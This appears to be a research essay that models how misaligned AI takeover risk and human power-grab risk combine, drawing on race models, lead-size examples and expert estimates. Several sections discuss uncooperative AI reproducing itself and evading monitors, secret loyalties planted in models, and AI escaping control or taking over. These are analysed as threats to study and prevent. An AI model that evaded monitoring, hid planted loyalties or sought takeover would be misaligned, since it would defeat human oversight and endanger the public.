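In the same example, better alignment cut the probability of misaligned takeover, m, by 0.05, but the probability of a power grab rose by 0.0125. Alignment work therefore reduced total risk by only 0.75 points for each point of misaligned takeover risk it prevented, compared with 1.45 points for a slower takeoff.

The total depends on how "fast" is defined. If it means more than three years of progress within a year, Davidson and Houlden's figure for the probability of a fast takeoff is 0.6 and the total is 0.406. If it means more than ten years of progress within a year, the probability is 0.2 and the total is 0.232. This gap somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because a stricter definition should also raise the risk within each category.

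A slowdown could also backfire. According to thezvi, Tom Davidson worries about a "dry tinder" problem, in which chips pile up during a slowdown and speed up progress when it ends. Kokotajlo shares the concern and thinks a race that resumed after a failed agreement might start with ten or even a hundred times more compute. Suppose a slowdown turns some fast takeoffs into slow ones, but the agreement sometimes breaks down and leads to a very fast takeoff with a total risk of 0.75. In the example, attempting a slowdown still lowers risk unless the agreement breaks down more than 72% of the time. That threshold is high because the example's invented numbers make fast takeoffs much riskier than slow ones.

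### Why a longer lead pulls the risks apart

A project that is six months ahead can use some of that time for safety work, while a project with no lead loses its position as soon as it pauses. In Plan C of *AI 2040*, companies tell the president that they can put 20% of their compute into safety research and still move comfortably faster than China.

The project also has to choose when to spend its lead. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers pausing at the level of capability where a project would prepare to hand work over to its AI systems. Continuing to that point before pausing probably carries a substantial risk of AI takeover along the way. But under Plan C, the paper concludes that accepting some of this early risk is probably better, because doing so leaves more time to make the handover safe.

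During the same months, no outside body has AI good enough to inspect the project's systems or resist them. A leader with good intentions might not exploit this. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* is written for such a leader, a fictional developer called Magma whose only aim is to minimise the risk of takeover by either AI or humans. But a rule that gives every leader more time would also give it to any who don't share that aim.

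A worked example shows how the two effects combine. All the numbers are invented, and the two outcomes count as equally bad. Let L be the lead in months and let u = e^(−L/12), which is 1 with no lead and shrinks towards 0 as the lead grows. Suppose that

m = 0.5u and h = 0.6(1 − u)

With no lead, misaligned takeover has a probability of 0.5 and nobody can seize power. With a very long lead, misaligned takeover doesn't happen, but h is 0.6. Putting both into the formula for the total gives

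T = 0.5u + (1 − 0.5u) × 0.6(1 − u) = 0.6 − 0.4u + 0.3u²

| Lead | m | h | Power grabs, (1 − m)h | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 months | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.470 |
| 4.9 months | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.467 |
| 12 months | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.493 |
| 24 months | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.551 |
| Very long | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 |

Total risk is lowest, at 0.467, when u is 2/3, which corresponds to a lead of about 4.9 months. Any lead between about two and nine months keeps total risk within roughly one percentage point of that minimum. A lead of 13 months is no better than no lead, but two-thirds of the risk then comes from power grabs, whereas with no lead all of it comes from misaligned takeover.

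Adding m and h would miss the minimum, because the sum, 0.6 − 0.1u, is lowest with no lead. The joint formula gives the lowest risk at a middle value because the chance of avoiding both outcomes is (1 − m)(1 − h), which is small when either factor is small.

### What the best lead depends on

The 4.9 months come from the shape of the invented curves, and modest changes to them move the answer a long way.

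| Change to the example | Best lead | Total risk at that lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 months | 0.467 |
| h levels off at 0.5 | 8.3 months | 0.438 |
| h levels off at 0.3 | As long as possible | 0.300 |
| m starts at 0.3 | None | 0.300 |
| m never falls below 0.2 | None | 0.500 |
| Safety improves four times as fast as unchecked power grows | About 9 months | 0.278 |
| Unchecked power grows four times as fast as safety improves | None | 0.500 |

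In the first four rows, where m falls from M to zero and h rises from zero to H as the lead grows, the best value of u is ½ + ½(1/M − 1/H). A result above 1 means that any lead makes things worse, and a result below 0 means that a longer lead always helps. The result depends only on the difference between 1/M and 1/H, so someone who thinks both risks are high and someone who thinks both are low can agree on the best lead.

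In the other rows, the curves have different shapes. In the fifth row, some misalignment risk remains however long the project waits, perhaps because nobody finds a solution with current methods. A longer lead then reduces misalignment risk too little to justify the extra power it gives the project.

The last two rows change the timing. In the original example, both effects build up over 12 months. If safety gains build up over 6 months and unchecked power over 24, a lead of about nine months brings total risk down to 0.278. With the timings reversed, total risk rises to a peak of about 0.67 at a lead of 17 months, then falls towards 0.6. The middle of the range, which was safest in the original example, therefore becomes the most dangerous.

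Which of these timings is more realistic depends partly on takeoff speed. In a faster takeoff, each month of lead creates a larger capability gap, so unchecked power builds up sooner. Safety gains would keep pace only if safety research sped up as much as everything else. A faster takeoff therefore probably moves the example towards the last row, and a lead that would be useful in a slow takeoff could be dangerous in a fast one.

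The leader may lose less than a month of its lead for each month it waits. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have fewer strong models to train on and fewer leaked algorithms to use. The leader's pause could then last longer than its nominal lead, and so could the period in which nobody can check the leader.

### Estimates under plans with more and less time

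Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, estimated the outcomes of each of its plans if the US attempted it from early 2029. The figures below are his medians, as Hamamoto reports them. Takeoff is the period from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over. The last column is approximate because it is what remains after subtracting the other two outcomes.

| Plan | Takeoff | Misaligned takeover | Great future | Neither |
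|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| C+: domestic regulation buys more time | 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| B: sabotage China and spend the longer lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| A: verified slowdown agreed with China | 6 years | 28% | 42% | 30% |

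How a project uses its time seems to matter at least as much as how much time it has. Plan C lasts only about five weeks longer than Plan D, yet it lowers the risk of misaligned takeover by 15 percentage points. Plan A adds almost five more years and lowers the risk by another 32 points. Plan D may put as little as 1% of resources into safety, and Lifland assumes about 200 researcher-years of safety work under that plan, compared with a million under Plan A.

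The 28% that remains after six years under Plan A suggests that m has a floor. In the fifth row of the table of changes, a floor of 0.2 was enough to make any lead harmful.

Plan A gains time by agreement, though, so nobody has to be far ahead. Plan B relies on a lead, and the comparison between B and C+ is what one would expect if leads raise h. Misaligned takeover is 5 points less likely under Plan B than under C+, but a great future is no more likely, so something else offsets the gain. It could be power concentration, which the authors mention among the dangers of a badly executed Plan B, or war, which sabotage makes more likely. The table doesn't separate the two.

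The table also gives a rough ceiling on h. If no power grab leads to a great future, the probability of a power grab is at most the "neither" column, so h is at most that column divided by the chance of avoiding misaligned takeover. This ceiling is 60% under Plan D, 50% under C and 42% under A. The true values could be far lower, because a future can fall short of great in many ways without a power grab. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* makes the related point that when AI arrives affects both the chance of avoiding takeover and how good the future is if takeover doesn't happen, so comparisons between scenarios have to track both.

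Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his precise figures, and his co-authors disagree with him and with one another. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the probability of misaligned takeover at about 20% under Plan C and 45% under Plan D. Kokotajlo puts it at about 70% and 90%. Although their estimates differ widely, both imply that using some of a lead for safety work lowers the risk by 20 to 25 percentage points.

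If their estimates for Plan D are used as the starting value of m in the lead-size example, and h still levels off at the invented 0.6, the best lead is about 3 months with Greenblatt's estimate and 18 months with Kokotajlo's. Someone who thinks a race would almost certainly end in misaligned takeover should therefore tolerate a much longer period of unchecked power than someone who thinks this less likely.

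### A model of the oversight race

Lifland and Greenblatt judged the outcomes directly, whereas the research group EleutherAI built a dynamical model in 2026, in which outcomes emerge from quantities that change over time. The model divides the AI labour used to build new AI into uncooperative and cooperative pools. Uncooperative labour is behaviour that a mature later audit would flag as undesirable and that tends to reproduce itself in successor systems. All other AI labour is cooperative. Human labour stays fixed, so its share shrinks as AI labour grows.

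Cooperative labour builds more cooperative AI, but some of its work accidentally produces uncooperative AI, a flow that EleutherAI calls leakage. Cooperative AI and people also build monitoring tools and fix the problems they find. Uncooperative AI reproduces itself and develops ways to evade the monitors. Evasion also grows on its own, because larger and more automated systems are harder to inspect. Once human labour has become negligible, the central equations are

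q′ = γ(U/F − q)

U = (1 − f)(k(1 − q) + rq)

f = s/(b + s + e)

Here q is the uncooperative share of AI labour, U is the uncooperative part of new production, and F is all new production. γ sets how quickly new systems replace old ones, k is the leakage rate, and r is how well uncooperative labour reproduces compared with cooperative labour. f is the share of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed, where s is fixed problems, b is problems found but not fixed, and e is accumulated evasion.

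In this feedback loop, more uncooperative labour adds to e, which lowers f, which lets more uncooperative labour through. Suppose, in a simplified case with invented numbers, that r is 1, leakage is 5% and fixing an uncooperative system always makes it cooperative. The uncooperative share then settles at about 10% if f is 0.3 and about 22% if f is 0.15.

In EleutherAI's central calibration, the share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. The group treats anything above 10% as high risk, a threshold it calls somewhat arbitrary. Three times as much monitoring, or fixing known problems about six times as fast, would bring the share below 10%. About 35% of the simulated futures end well. Observed misbehaviour is a useful warning sign, but a low rate does not guarantee a good outcome. Of the simulated futures where the observed rate is at or below today's level when AI labour first equals human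 labour, 60% end well, and for every good path there is a bad one that looks almost identical.

These results depend heavily on the calibration's assumption that all observed misbehaviour is self-reproducing, which is not true today. If only a tenth of it were self-reproducing, the uncooperative share would end at about 1.5%. EleutherAI says in its plain-language companion, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, that the most important thing to understand is what happens when misbehaviour no longer needs human help.

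The model also appears to contradict the idea that speed raises m. It measures time by growth in AI labour rather than in months, so a faster takeoff follows the same trajectory in less time and ends in the same place. This result depends on everything speeding up together, including monitoring, repairs and the replacement of old systems. EleutherAI lists the limits of human pace as one reason the rates might differ, and it leaves out governments' reactions. Speed raises m to the extent that some of the safety work proceeds at a human pace.

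The time available is short either way. Among simulated futures that end above 20%, the median future passes that level about 1.4 years after AI labour equals human labour, and the fastest quarter do so within about five months. These times assume 2.4 doublings of AI labour a year. At that rate, a sevenfold gain would take 14 months, but in *AI 2027* it takes four to six months.

When EleutherAI tried to reproduce *AI 2027*, in which a misaligned system appears suddenly, it had to raise leakage to 90%. Holding the uncooperative share to just over 10% then took about 30 times as much monitoring and repair relative to AI progress. In the scenario's recovery, AI progress slows tenfold and safety investment rises, by EleutherAI's estimate, tenfold. If returns to safety spending grow with its square root, the extra investment contributes a factor of about three, which combines with the slowdown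 to give roughly 30. Slowing down helps in this calculation because the same safety effort covers less new AI.

### What the model would need to represent concentrated power

EleutherAI's model has no equivalent of h. It treats all AI development as one pool, so no project can lead another. It also measures good behaviour by what developers want, so AI workers loyal to an executive could help plan a coup and still count as cooperative.

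Several changes would bring the model closer to a joint one. It would have to split the pool into projects whose AI labour grows at different rates, with some flow of algorithms between them so that a lead could open and close, and split the cooperative share further by whom the systems serve. It would also need to define outcomes, because an uncooperative share of 25% describes the workforce, not the probability of takeover. A power grab would need its own condition, such as one project's AI labour exceeding everyone else's by some factor while most of it serves a few people.

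In the model, the share of human labour falls steadily, and so does people's role in building and monitoring AI. In a real project, the same decline would remove the staff who could refuse an order or report a planted loyalty, so this variable could feed into h as well as m.

The equations suggest how secret loyalties would behave if planted loyalty is treated as leakage that someone adds deliberately. If the planter controls the audits, f is zero for that trait. If loyal systems also reproduce as well as others, their share approaches 100% for as long as the planting continues, however slow it is. If outside auditors found and fixed even a tenth of the planted behaviour in each round, then with planting at 1% the share would settle at about 8%. A model of secret loyalties would therefore need an estimate of how much outside auditors can see, and that estimate should fall as the lead grows.

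## How the number of competing projects affects both risks

The lead-size example assumed a fixed gap between the leading project and the next. Competition helps to determine that gap, and also how much of its lead a project is willing to use for safety work. More projects tend to mean less safety work in each, which raises m. They also mean more outsiders with AI good enough to inspect or resist any one project, which lowers h. Economists have modeled the effect on safety work in detail, but the argument about outside checks is still almost entirely verbal.

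### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a game that several later models extend. Teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, is how fast it could go without precautions. Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

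A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the stronger one is ahead by Δ. If the stronger team chooses safety s, the weaker one can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Overtaking would give the weaker team a payoff of about s − Δ, whereas losing gives it s(1 − e). It therefore prefers to lose as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The stronger team can raise its safety to that level and still win, so the probability of disaster is

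1 − Δ/e if Δ is less than e, and 0 otherwise

If two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the probability of disaster is 40%. If enmity rises to 1, the probability is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.25, the stronger team chooses full safety.

The result depends on what information the teams have. The next table gives the average probability of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

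| Enmity | Teams know neither capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A weak team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to gamble. Knowing both capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own, because a team far behind gives up and lets the leader be careful. *Information Hazards in AI Races* identifies the same two opposing effects, with rivals competing less when they learn that they are far apart and cutting corners on safety when they learn that they are close.

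Extra teams make the race more dangerous. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level equal to the smaller of μ/(ne) and 1, where μ is the importance of skill relative to risk-taking and e is the enmity between teams. With e equal to 0.5 and μ equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 0 for two teams, 33% for three and 60% for five. If μ is 2, the probability is 0 for two or three teams and 20% for five.

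The race also leaves the racers worse off by their own standards. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the game for firms, gives a formula for the average payoff. For two firms with an enmity of 1 that know neither their own capability nor each other's, the payoff is 0.25 each, half of what each would get if they agreed on full safety.

### Fear of domination as a cause of misalignment

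Power concentration enters this game only through enmity. A team that expects a winning rival to rule over it has high enmity, so it cuts its safety and makes a misalignment disaster more likely. The fear has this effect even if the rival has no such plans.

In a joint model, for example, suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and each believes there is a 0.5 probability that the other would seize power if it won. If they consider a power grab as bad as a disaster, enmity is 0.5, and the table gives an m of 0.417. If they are right about each other, h is 0.5 and the total is 0.417 + 0.583 × 0.5 = 0.71. Now suppose that new safeguards lower the probability of a power grab to 0.25 and that both teams trust the safeguards. Enmity falls to 0.25, m falls to 0.229, and the total falls to 0.42. If only h had fallen, the total would have been 0.56, so nearly half of the improvement comes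 from the teams racing less hard.

Safeguards that rivals can't see or don't believe in would miss that half. Conversely, a plot that nobody suspects raises h without affecting enmity. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states in this way, with risk-taking that depends on enmity, the rivals' relative technical knowledge, and how much performance they give up for safety.

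### Racing towards a loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives conditions under which even a very large disaster doesn't deter racers, although it would kill or disempower everyone, including them. If a player faces the same chance of total loss whether or not it races, the expected loss from catastrophe doesn't affect its decision. Racing is then the better choice even if it gives the player only a low chance of controlling the AI, because whoever comes second has no chance.

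Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at least as well as people. When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe harms a firm whether or not it is in the market, so it may as well try to win.

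In a hypothetical race, a firm values a safe victory at 1 and doom at −3, and 30% of victories lead to doom, whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 to the firm. A rival's victory is worth −0.3 × 3 = −0.9, because the firm bears the same risk without the prize.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more firms make the race riskier even if the industry's total resources stay the same, because each firm spends a larger share on speed. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on risk changes sign at the critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make the outcome safer because firms spend some of them on safety.

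These results depend on whether restraint by one player lowers the danger for everyone. In *Strategic Preemption* it doesn't, so restraint has no value. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can credibly commit to moving slowly leads its rivals to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Roussel and colleagues find an intermediate case, in which a front-runner that fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway pauses, while the laggard still prefers to race because it could close the gap.

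### How much each extra lab adds

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a quantitative model of the race between frontier labs. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab knows more about how to handle each level of capability when it reaches it. A catastrophe at any lab, which Gan interprets as misalignment, wipes out what every lab stands to gain.

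The labs also compete for commercial leadership, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds. A lab that is one year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's chance of winning. In equilibrium, a lab accepts another month of delay only if that month would cut the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The term Nr is larger than r because each lab counts only its own fraction of the hazard that its speed adds. The other term is what a lab gains by taking the prize from its rivals. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at a half, the threshold is 8.3%. A rule that set one speed for all labs would use a threshold of 0.25%, because the industry gains nothing when the prize moves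 from one lab to another.

| Labs | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose κ so that three labs would spend half of their computing power on capability. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the values themselves, but they also depend on the inputs. If the probability for three racing labs is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

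The calibration also fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, such as the one-year takeoff in Plan D, because no value of κ would lead labs to spend exactly half. If κ keeps its original value and the takeoff would last 12 months at half-spending, labs spend as much as they can on capability, and the probability of catastrophe is 79%.

Unilateral restraint reduces risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three labs slows to the speed the common rule would set, the other two cut their capability share only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would bring.

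Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord asks each company for internal controls on its models, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It is voluntary and doesn't limit speed, so each lab in the model still gains as much from going faster. The audits might lead labs to do more safety research, but safer labs also race harder. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs would increase their capability share from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. With the same safety share under a common rule, the probability would be 4%.

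The prize in this model is a market, and it would be larger if a lab's leaders also expected victory to bring political control. With κ unchanged, the probability of catastrophe is 49% when the prize makes up a quarter of what the labs stand to gain, 75% when it makes up half, and 81% when it makes up three-quarters. Hope of dominating others can therefore raise m, just as fear of domination does in the game of Armstrong and colleagues.

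### When rivals can hold one another back

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed for the whole takeoff, so none can respond if a rival breaks a promise. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, and more likely the further past it the firm gets. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

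What happens depends on the effective hazard, a single figure for how dangerous it is to race from the safety threshold onwards.

| Effective hazard | What firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Race; they cannot stay at the threshold together for good |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either race or stay at the threshold |
| Above (1 − g)α | Stay at the threshold; permanent racing is not stable |

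If α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 0.9 of top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, which means that much smaller dangers are enough to sustain restraint. Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer to pace themselves, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone, because a rival that expects a race will use the time to catch up.

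Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm's internal progress becomes visible only after a delay, the firm can build a lead before its rival notices, and a longer delay makes this more tempting. With the profit figures above, a safety speed of 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9 beyond the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing breaks down once the delay exceeds 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is only 0.09. The unit is arbitrary, but the comparison shows that firms need much more up-to-date information about each other when the danger is moderate than when it is severe.

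*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg, 2026), which presents a related model, assumes that a pause removes all future risk, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up. Poor monitoring is still harmful. If monitoring is very noisy, news of one firm's pause arrives too late for the other to respond, and there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With low trust, every equilibrium ends this way.

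### What the models report about power

| Model | Disaster | What the winner gets | What it implies about power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's AI fails | A victory that rivals may fear | Nothing; the fear is an input |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Doom from unsafe AGI | Being first to AGI | Nothing; the number of firms is an input |
| Gan | Misalignment at any lab | Commercial leadership | Each lab's chance of leading the market |
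| Fudenberg and Koh | A disaster that ends both firms' profits | Higher profits | How large a capability gap persists |

None of the four calculates h. Their most useful output for that purpose is the capability gap, which a joint model could convert into a probability that others fail to check the leader. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that race at full speed keep their initial gap. When the firms are pacing and start close enough to the threshold, the leader waits until its rival catches up. Restraint then lowers the probability of disaster and removes the lead. Getting both benefits depends on the follower catching up, so a rule that froze every firm at its current capability would slow the race but preserve the gap.

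Gan's result on open source also bears on both risks. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of its own research, so all would slow to the common-rule speed. No lab's executives would have better algorithms than those at other labs. But Gan notes that real releases come late and that labs keep some research private. The model also leaves out the fact that foreign rivals would receive the findings.

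### Several projects, several chances to fail

More projects can also raise m without any racing, because each one is another chance for something to go wrong. If each of n projects has a probability p of causing a misaligned takeover, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Failures probably aren't independent. Projects train their models in similar ways, hire from the same group of researchers and learn one another's methods, so a flaw that one project misses may be present in the others. In the next table, each project has a 10% chance of failure. The middle column shows the case where half of that chance comes from a flaw all projects share and half from independent mistakes.

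| Projects | Independent failures | Half from a shared flaw | All from a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 27% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |

The formula treats p as fixed, but race models imply that p rises when rivals appear. If competition doubled p from 10% to 20%, three projects with independent failures would have a 49% chance of at least one takeover. That is 39 points higher than the risk from a single project without rivals. About 17 of those points would come from having more projects and 22 from racing. However, a failure in one project may not become a takeover if aligned AI in another project can contain it.

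Gan calculates his results under two assumptions. Under the first, used in the earlier table, an extra lab adds danger only by making the others hurry. Under the second, each lab carries its own hazard, as in the formula. Labs may then race less hard as their number grows, because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize, but overall risk still rises with each additional lab from one to five.

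The number of possible plotters also grows with the number of projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leaders of each project attempt a power grab with probability 0.1. If there is only one project and an attempt has an 80% chance of success, h is 8%. If there are three projects, and facing two rivals with comparable AI lowers each attempt's chance of success to 15%, h is about 4.4%. Three projects are safer than one in this respect as long as each attempt's chance of success is below about 27%.

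Combining these figures with the table gives a total risk of 17% for one project and 23% for three if half of each project's failures come from a shared flaw. If all failures come from a shared flaw, three projects are safer, at 14%. So even without racing, the safer number of projects depends on how similar their mistakes are. Auditors could study this similarity by checking whether models from different labs misbehave in the same situations.

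### A single Western project

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), a self-described rough research note, Hadshar and Davidson consider whether the United States and its allies should merge their AI projects, looking at racing, power concentration and information security.

Merging Western projects into one would stop them racing one another. Hadshar and Davidson expect this benefit to be smaller than it looks, because regulation could also slow several projects, and competition sometimes helps safety, for instance when firms scrutinise each other's systems or publish safety research to appear responsible.

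Merging US projects could help or hurt the US in its race with China. Pooling chips might give the US a longer lead and therefore more time to pause later. But China might merge its own projects in response, a government project might be slow and bureaucratic, and a project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China would be hard to pause.

The effect on information security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could draw on the government's best defences. It would also attract earlier and more serious attacks, and if it grew large enough, it might have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller projects together. Forethought thinks a merger would be more likely to keep models from weaker thieves than from China, which has the means to steal them and would have an even stronger motive after a merger.

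A single project more clearly raises the risk of power concentration. It would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing or detect secret loyalties in its models. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would fall further behind. It would also work more closely with the US government, which would remove one of the independent centres of power that might resist a coup. Designers could add checks, such as letting several companies adapt and sell the project's models, but the project could later abandon these checks, whereas competing firms have to serve customers to survive.

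Hadshar and Davidson are very unsure whether a merger would be good. Their best guess is that it would be bad because it would concentrate power, partly because they think merging wouldn't reduce AI takeover risk by much. Gan's model suggests a larger reduction. With only one lab (N = 1), the threshold is r, the same as under a common rule, so the takeoff would last 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 6%.

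The strength of any criticism based on this depends on how dangerous the race is. The table assumes h is 10% with three projects and shows how high it could rise with a single project before the merger increased total risk.

| Assumption | m with three projects | m with one project | h at which the merger stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's main case | 75% | 5.8% | 76% |
| Gan's lower case | 25% | 3.8% | 30% |
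| Merger barely reduces takeover risk | 25% | 20% | 16% |

Someone who accepts Gan's main case should favour the merger unless it makes a power grab very likely. Under the last assumption, which is closest to Hadshar and Davidson's view, a six-point rise in h is enough to make the merger a mistake.

Gan's model has no foreign rival, which biases it towards the merger. A Western project that still raced China would take less than 69 months. The model also supports one of Forethought's points. Three labs under a common rule go exactly as slowly as one lab alone, so an enforceable rule would reduce m by the same amount without removing the competitors that keep h down. The case for a merger is therefore strongest if governments can merge companies but can't regulate them, which would be unusual.

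### An international project

The philosopher William MacAskill, also of Forethought, has proposed a project that several governments would own and govern together. He and Hadshar have suggested as a model Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States began with a majority of the votes, and its share shrank as other countries joined.

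One president or executive would find it harder to redirect the AI in a multinational project than in a national one, because other governments would sit on the board and could demand to inspect the systems. That should lower h. But a multinational project would still put the most capable AI in one place, unlike several competing companies, and the member governments could collude or be shut out once they were no longer needed.

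A joint project's effect on misalignment risk (m) depends on who joins. If all the serious competitors join, the project can slow down without being overtaken. If it excludes China, much of the race remains and China still fears domination, which raises enmity and makes both sides less careful.

### Races between states

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue, without a formal model, that the beliefs that would motivate states to race to superintelligence also show why the race is self-defeating. A state would join because it expects a decisive military advantage. If its rivals also expect the winner to gain one, they have reason to attack before the race is over. AI that powerful would be hard to control, and it would free whoever commanded it from checks on their power at home. The assumption that superintelligence is decisive therefore implies that a race raises m, h and the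 risk of war.

Rendall and colleagues trace three dangers to a race and regard two of them, being overtaken and war, as familiar from past arms races. They suggest that pressure for speed could lead weaker nuclear powers to automate launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Outsiders can't count AI systems as they count missiles, so two governments might each go to war expecting to win. Governments could also be quick to strike if they feared, even mistakenly, that the balance was about to shift.

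Their third danger, loss of control, has no precedent. A state with superintelligence might come to rule a world order that has never had a ruler, but if the AI escapes control, the AI would rule instead. Only this danger falls entirely under m. Being overtaken counts towards h if it leaves a small group in charge, and a war that nobody wins counts towards neither probability, so a joint model of m and h understates the case against racing.

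Rendall and colleagues also report doubts that anyone could gain a decisive advantage. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and others think that espionage would soon eliminate any lead. If they are right, both the danger of conquest and the motive for racing are weaker. Developers could still lose control of an AI system, however, because a system can escape them without being able to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent.

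The race models and the verbal arguments seem to disagree about whether racing is in a competitor's interest. *Against racing to AGI* argues that it is in nobody's interest, because cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would bring most of the benefits at much less risk. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race because it is in their interest when others are racing. Both can be right if the hazard lies between the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In that range, each side does best by pacing itself if it expects the other to do the same, and by racing if it doesn't. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

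## What experts estimate for each risk

Race models take the probability of catastrophe as an input. A joint model needs estimates of both m and h, preferably from the same people. Many people have published a probability that AI will take over or kill most of humanity, but few of them have also published one for a human power grab.

### Tom Davidson's estimates

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's coup report, has estimated both risks. In August 2025, on the AXRP episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the host Daniel Filan asked him how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States. Davidson said 10%, called the number "very made up", and added that his probability for AI takeover was about the same. He gave no time frame for either estimate.

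He did explain where the 10% came from. He thinks it fairly likely that only a few companies will build superintelligent AI, that their executives or the government will control it with few checks, and that some of these people will use it to increase their influence. He thinks it less likely, at about 40%, that somebody will then do something egregious, such as planting a secret loyalty, before the world puts safeguards in place. He also gave about a 40% chance that such a plot would work. Multiplying these two figures gives 16%, so his overall 10% implies about 63% for the earlier steps combined. As he talked, he began to think the total should be higher, because a coup could come from a company or from the head of state, and he might need to add the two routes together.

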